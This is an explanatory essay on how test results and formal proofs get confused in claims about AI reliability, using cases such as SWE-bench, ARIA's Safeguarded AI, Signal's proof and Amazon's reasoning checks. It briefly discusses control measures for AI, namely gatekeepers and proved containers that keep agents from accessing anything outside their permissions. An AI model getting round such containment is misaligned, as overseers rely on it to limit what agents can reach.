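Monitoring can also reduce how much anyone has to prove about a trained model. An engineer can let a neural network control a machine while a monitor checks that the machine stays within safe limits. If the machine nears those limits, a simple backup controller takes over. The proof then has to cover the monitor, the backup and the machine's physics, but needs to assume very little about the network. This approach suits machines that have a safe state to return to and physics that engineers understand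 well. A power grid is a plausible but difficult case. A conversation with a chatbot has no obvious equivalent to the safe state or the well-understood physics.

### The British programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple founded at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in 2024, and the original plan was to train specialised AI, use it with quantitative guarantees in areas such as energy, and build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals.

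Much of this has changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had dropped the specialised AI because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the abilities the programme needed. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, records that ARIA then cancelled its second call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA had hoped to show a safer way to offer powerful AI, but had come to think that high-risk models would be openly available anyway. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally capable model without one.

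In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. Energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials are still on its list of possible uses, and the physical projects that had already started were to be completed.

None of these reasons is that world models proved impossible to build, so the change of plan does not show that the critics were right. But it does make the main public attempt to test the idea on physical systems much smaller. Ammann also accepts part of the critics' argument. She expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question and not another one, which was Dickson's point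 about chatbots.

ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove properties of widely used software and hardware. One aim is to contain AI agents by keeping them from accessing anything they don't have permission to use. A proof that the container works would be about ordinary software and would not depend on how the agent inside behaves.

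## How test results and proofs are confused in debates about AI reliability

Someone who proves that such a container works could fairly call it "verified", but many people who heard this would think the agent inside had been verified. Mistakes like this are common, partly because people use the same few words for test results and proofs.

### What "correct" and "verified" can mean

On a benchmark, "correct" usually means that an answer matched a key or that a program passed some tests. In mathematics, it can now mean that a proof checker accepted a proof. In November 2026, AI-assisted work produced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Was software just always too complex for humans?*, calls the proof's 17 million lines "certified correct", although nobody yet understands how the proof works.

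The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified refers to the benchmark's tasks, which OpenAI had software developers screen in 2024 to remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Researchers still mark a model's repairs by running tests, so a score of 85% means that 85% of the repairs passed their tests, not that anyone verified them.

AI developers also train models with "verifiable rewards", a term that covers both checking answers and checking reasoning. A model earns these rewards when a program can confirm its output. The program usually compares a final answer with a key or runs some tests, so a lucky guess earns the full reward. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, instead earned its rewards from Lean, which Nature Asia reports allows automatic verification of the reasoning, not just the answer.

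Even specialists in proof use the word "verification" loosely. Wayne (2019), in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, describes formal verification as the study of how to prove things correct, including both code and abstract designs. If one engineer proves a design correct and another proves the program that implements it correct, both will say that they verified the system.

### A passed benchmark

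SWE-bench's leaderboard gives the percentage of issues that each model "resolved". An issue counts as resolved when the edited code passes the tests, so calling it resolved assumes that passing code is correct. Claude Opus 4.8's repairs passed the tests for 425 of the 500 issues, but 134 of those repairs failed a further test from SWE-Proof's auditor. If the auditor was right every time, the model resolved at most 291 issues, or 58% rather than 85%.

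The score supports only the claim that, on similar tasks, the model will write code that passes similar tests about 85% of the time.

### A checked proof and the model that wrote it

A guide to AlphaProof on VIPS's engineering course site lists "Provably correct outputs" among the model's strengths and explains that Lean catches errors. But Lean can catch errors only if some of the model's outputs are wrong. "Provably correct" describes only the outputs that Lean accepts, which result from using the model and the checker together.

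Readers can learn little about how often a model is right from a list of its accepted proofs. If the checker never accepts an invalid proof, every proof on the list is valid, whether the model succeeds at every attempt or once in ten thousand. Calculating the success rate also requires the number of failed attempts.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) compares how one model wrote specifications and proofs for a cryptographic library with and without CryptoProver, a system that directs the model, supplies it with written skills and makes its work pass a series of checks. When the model worked inside CryptoProver, the verifier Verus confirmed all 2,031 of its checks with no errors. Five compiler errors and two verification errors remained when the model worked without this support. Even in the successful run, the model wrote a false intermediate specification,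 which it corrected after a machine-checked counterexample.

Most tasks people give an AI model have no proof checker to verify the results. Even within mathematics, some work is formally checked and some is not. In OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers, the three retracted over a sign error had no Lean code. Proving a hard theorem is good evidence that a model is capable, and a capable model may well make fewer mistakes on other tasks. But the proof establishes only the theorem, so how many fewer has to be measured.

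### What headlines made of the Signal proof

DeepMind's theorems about Signal's encryption code cover certain security properties of one-to-one conversations. The day after the announcement, the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026) ran a report with a headline that translates roughly as "Your WhatsApp chats are safe, Google DeepMind has proved". The technology site 9to5Mac also claimed in a headline that the analysis proved WhatsApp's encryption secure.

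*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* points out that the proof did not cover WhatsApp's software, although WhatsApp adopted Signal's protocol years ago. For the proof, DeepMind's researchers compiled version 0.105.4 of Signal's library for Linux on 64-bit ARM processors. They expect the results to carry over even to Signal's own phone apps only if those apps run the protocol code unchanged.

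Other coverage described the right program but overstated what had been proved about it. TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter After Major Service Outages?* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a podcast, suggests that such methods could prove important code "free of bugs and backdoors". It also explains, correctly, that a proof guarantees that code meets its specification. The two claims are equivalent only if the specification excludes every bug. A specification about secrecy can't do that, because a messaging program that lost every message would still keep them all secret.

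Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, warned against this "zero bugs" interpretation and listed crashes and memory leaks among the things nobody had checked. But he said the proof showed that no bug in the library could break the specified security rules. That is still too broad because, as EconoTimes noted, the proof left out key generation.

Deep Tech Stars' *Formal verification, explained* makes the general claim in its strongest form, that formal verification proves bugs "cannot exist". Its invented example is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds people's money. The contract passes 15 tests and an audit, and then an attacker drains $200 million from it. In the happier version of the story, someone first proves that

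for every caller other than the owner, the withdraw function rejects the call,

and the attack fails. This theorem does stop strangers from withdrawing money. But suppose the contract has a second function that changes the owner, and its programmer forgot to restrict who can call it. The attacker calls that function first, becomes the owner and withdraws everything. The theorem remains true throughout.

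Specialists can also disagree about what a proof covers. In February 2026 the company Cryspen wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of its cryptographic library, libcrux. The *Cryspen Series* (2026), by Symbolic Software, a firm in a dispute with Cryspen, reported three bugs in response. Two were in the formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, and the third was in a correctness proof that Cryspen had documented as complete. Cryspen could say that a mistake in a specification is not a bug in the code, but if the code gives the right result where the specification requires a wrong one, no valid proof can show that the code meets the specification.

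### A logic engine behind a translator

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's rules. The customer uploads a document, such as a company's leave policy, and a language model translates it into formal logic. Language models also translate each question and the chatbot's answer. A solver, a program that works out what follows from logical statements, then decides whether the answer agrees with the policy. In its August 2025 launch announcement, Amazon advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" and "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations.

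The 99% accuracy figure describes the whole pipeline, not the proof alone, and most of the doubt lies in the translations into logic. Suppose the policy gives leave to staff with more than 12 months' service, and an employee writes that she has been there "since last winter". If the translator records this as 14 months when the correct figure is 11, the solver correctly deduces that she qualifies, and the chatbot gives her a wrong answer that has passed a logical check. Amazon's service makes several translations and checks whether they disagree, which helps unless they all contain the same mistake.

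The check may still be very useful. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that the check misjudges 1% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it approves 9,405 of the 9,500 correct ones and 5 of the 500 wrong ones. About 0.05% of the approved answers are then wrong, a hundredth of the original rate. But this is a statistical claim, which holds only if the customer's questions resemble the ones Amazon tested. The 99% was also probably the best result rather than the usual one, since the claim is "up to" 99%.

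Tolmach and Klaus give an example of how a translator can defeat a proof checker. It comes from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one of these models a deliberately false step:

3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51.

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 45, because 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. The model translated the false step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept the false step as a theorem. Every specially trained translator tested made this kind of silent correction, and the problem was worst in those most accurate on true statements.

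Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean could process 89.5% of the translated statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals. These results concern mathematics, not leave policies, so they don't give an error rate for Amazon's service, but they show why a reliable solver doesn't guarantee an accurate translation.

### Bugs found while formalising code

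Boris Cherny reported that Claude had formalised one of Anthropic's programming kits and produced 16 sets of bug fixes. According to Tolmach and Klaus, some readers concluded from this that verification was now "a prompt away". Others replied that nobody knew what such proofs verified.

The bugs were real, but finding them required much less than a proof does. Suppose Claude's formal model of the code is wrong in places. If the model suggests a bug, a programmer can try the same input on the real program, so a false alarm wastes only a little time. But when the model suggests no bug, the programmer has no particular input to try, and a mistake in the model can hide a fault even though every theorem about the model is still valid.

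Such mistakes are common. In a benchmark called SysMoBench, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several computers. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a description of ZooKeeper, which also keeps copies of its data on several computers, a model stored votes as a set. When a server switched its vote from A to B, the set kept both votes, whereas the real program overwrites the first. The leading models' descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code.

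Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code by fixed rules that someone has proved correct or tested. It takes less work to run the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. That comparison is a test, so a proof about an AI-written model of a program usually depends on test results for evidence that the model matches the program.

### Treating unproved software as unreliable

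Hansen (2026) comes close to the opposite mistake in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*. He thinks AI is speeding up bad programming practices, and that the only way forward is to verify as much existing software as possible, down to its foundations, and rewrite the rest.

Hansen has good reasons to want more proofs, but the lack of a proof is weak evidence that a program is bad. Until recently, almost no software had a proof, and much of it worked. Madhavapeddy writes that decades of human-written code are turning out to be full of bugs. If Hoare was right that most bugs rarely cause errors, a program can be full of bugs and still hardly ever fail. Waymo's cars have no proof of safety, but they have a much better injury record than human drivers.

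Rewriting a library that has run for twenty years on millions of machines also means starting without its long record of behaviour. A proof can make up for this where it covers what users need. The old program may still be the safer choice for everything outside the specification, such as speed or tolerance of slightly malformed files.

The argument is much stronger for code that an AI wrote last week, which has no track record either. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) notes that AI agents leave people with an incomplete understanding of their programs, so people need some other reason for confidence. If such code has few tests and no proof, it is sensible to conclude that nobody knows how reliable it is.

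### Naming the property

Three days after the Signal announcement, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) proposed that people stop using the term "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved, and list the proof's assumptions.

Keles thinks the shorthand used to do little harm. When people called seL4 or CompCert verified, they could assume that the property was serious, because the proofs took years, the researchers' reputations depended on them, and reviewers and later users examined the work. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, and most of it will never get such scrutiny.

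Keles also argues that people can check a bug report more easily than a proof. A bug report claims that the program misbehaves on a particular input, and anyone can test that by running the program on it. A proof makes a claim about every input, and although the proof checker checks the steps, people still have to check the definitions, the model of the machine and the checker itself. A mistake in any of these can undermine the result. He therefore tends to believe people who say they found a bug, but is much less sure when they say they verified a system.

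The comparison is somewhat unfair to proofs. A bug report is easy to check because the claim in it is so small, and no number of bug reports can show that a program is free of bugs. Someone who wants to use testing as evidence that a program has no bugs needs a record of clean runs, and has to judge whether the inputs were typical, the runs independent and the oracle sound. Those judgements can be as hard as reading definitions. Even a bug report requires agreement about what the program should do, as the false report about the date of Easter showed.

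Supporters of proofs can also point out that a good proof makes its assumptions easy to find. CryptoProver's final result rested on 48 axioms, all already in the trusted library, and people wrote and independently validated a formal version of the relevant encryption standard. Such work is also becoming affordable. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust code. According to the paper, Lean detected "most hallucinations and errors". Lean can't be expected to detect all of them, because a wrong specification can still be valid Lean code.

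None of this counts against the proposal itself. Keles is very optimistic about proofs, and it is easy to state what both of these projects proved. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a way to protect AI agents' stored memory from tampering, does this in an appendix that names the theorems Lean checked for a single user. The appendix also lists parts that Lean did not check, including the protocol for sharing memory between users and the probability bounds.

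However, a list of caveats may not be enough. Keles praises DeepMind for stating the limits of its Signal proof, but misleading headlines appeared anyway. People repeat the headline and not the appendix, so the headline also has to name the property that was proved. "AI proves that Signal's code protects old messages if keys leak" would fit, though it leaves out the assumptions.

### Four questions to ask

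Readers can tell a test result from a proof, whatever the result is called, by asking which property was checked, on which inputs, under which assumptions, and what checked it. Asking about the inputs is often the quickest way to tell. A tester can list the inputs or say how they were sampled, while a proof applies to every input that meets a stated condition.

| Claim | Which property? | On which inputs? | Under which assumptions? | Checked by what? |
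|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI "resolved" a SWE-bench issue | The edited code passes the tests | The ones in those tests | The tests reflect what the issue asks for | Running the code |
| A fuzzed library "never crashes" | The test program exits normally | Every input under 64 MB | The models of Linux and the processor are accurate | Rocq's proof checker |
| Signal's encryption is "proved secure" | Named properties, such as forward secrecy | Every one-to-one exchange the theorems allow | The ciphers are sound and the keys are good | Lean's kernel |
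| Amazon's service finds an answer "valid" | The translated answer follows from the translated policy | That question and answer | Both translations are faithful | A solver for the logic, and language models for the translations |
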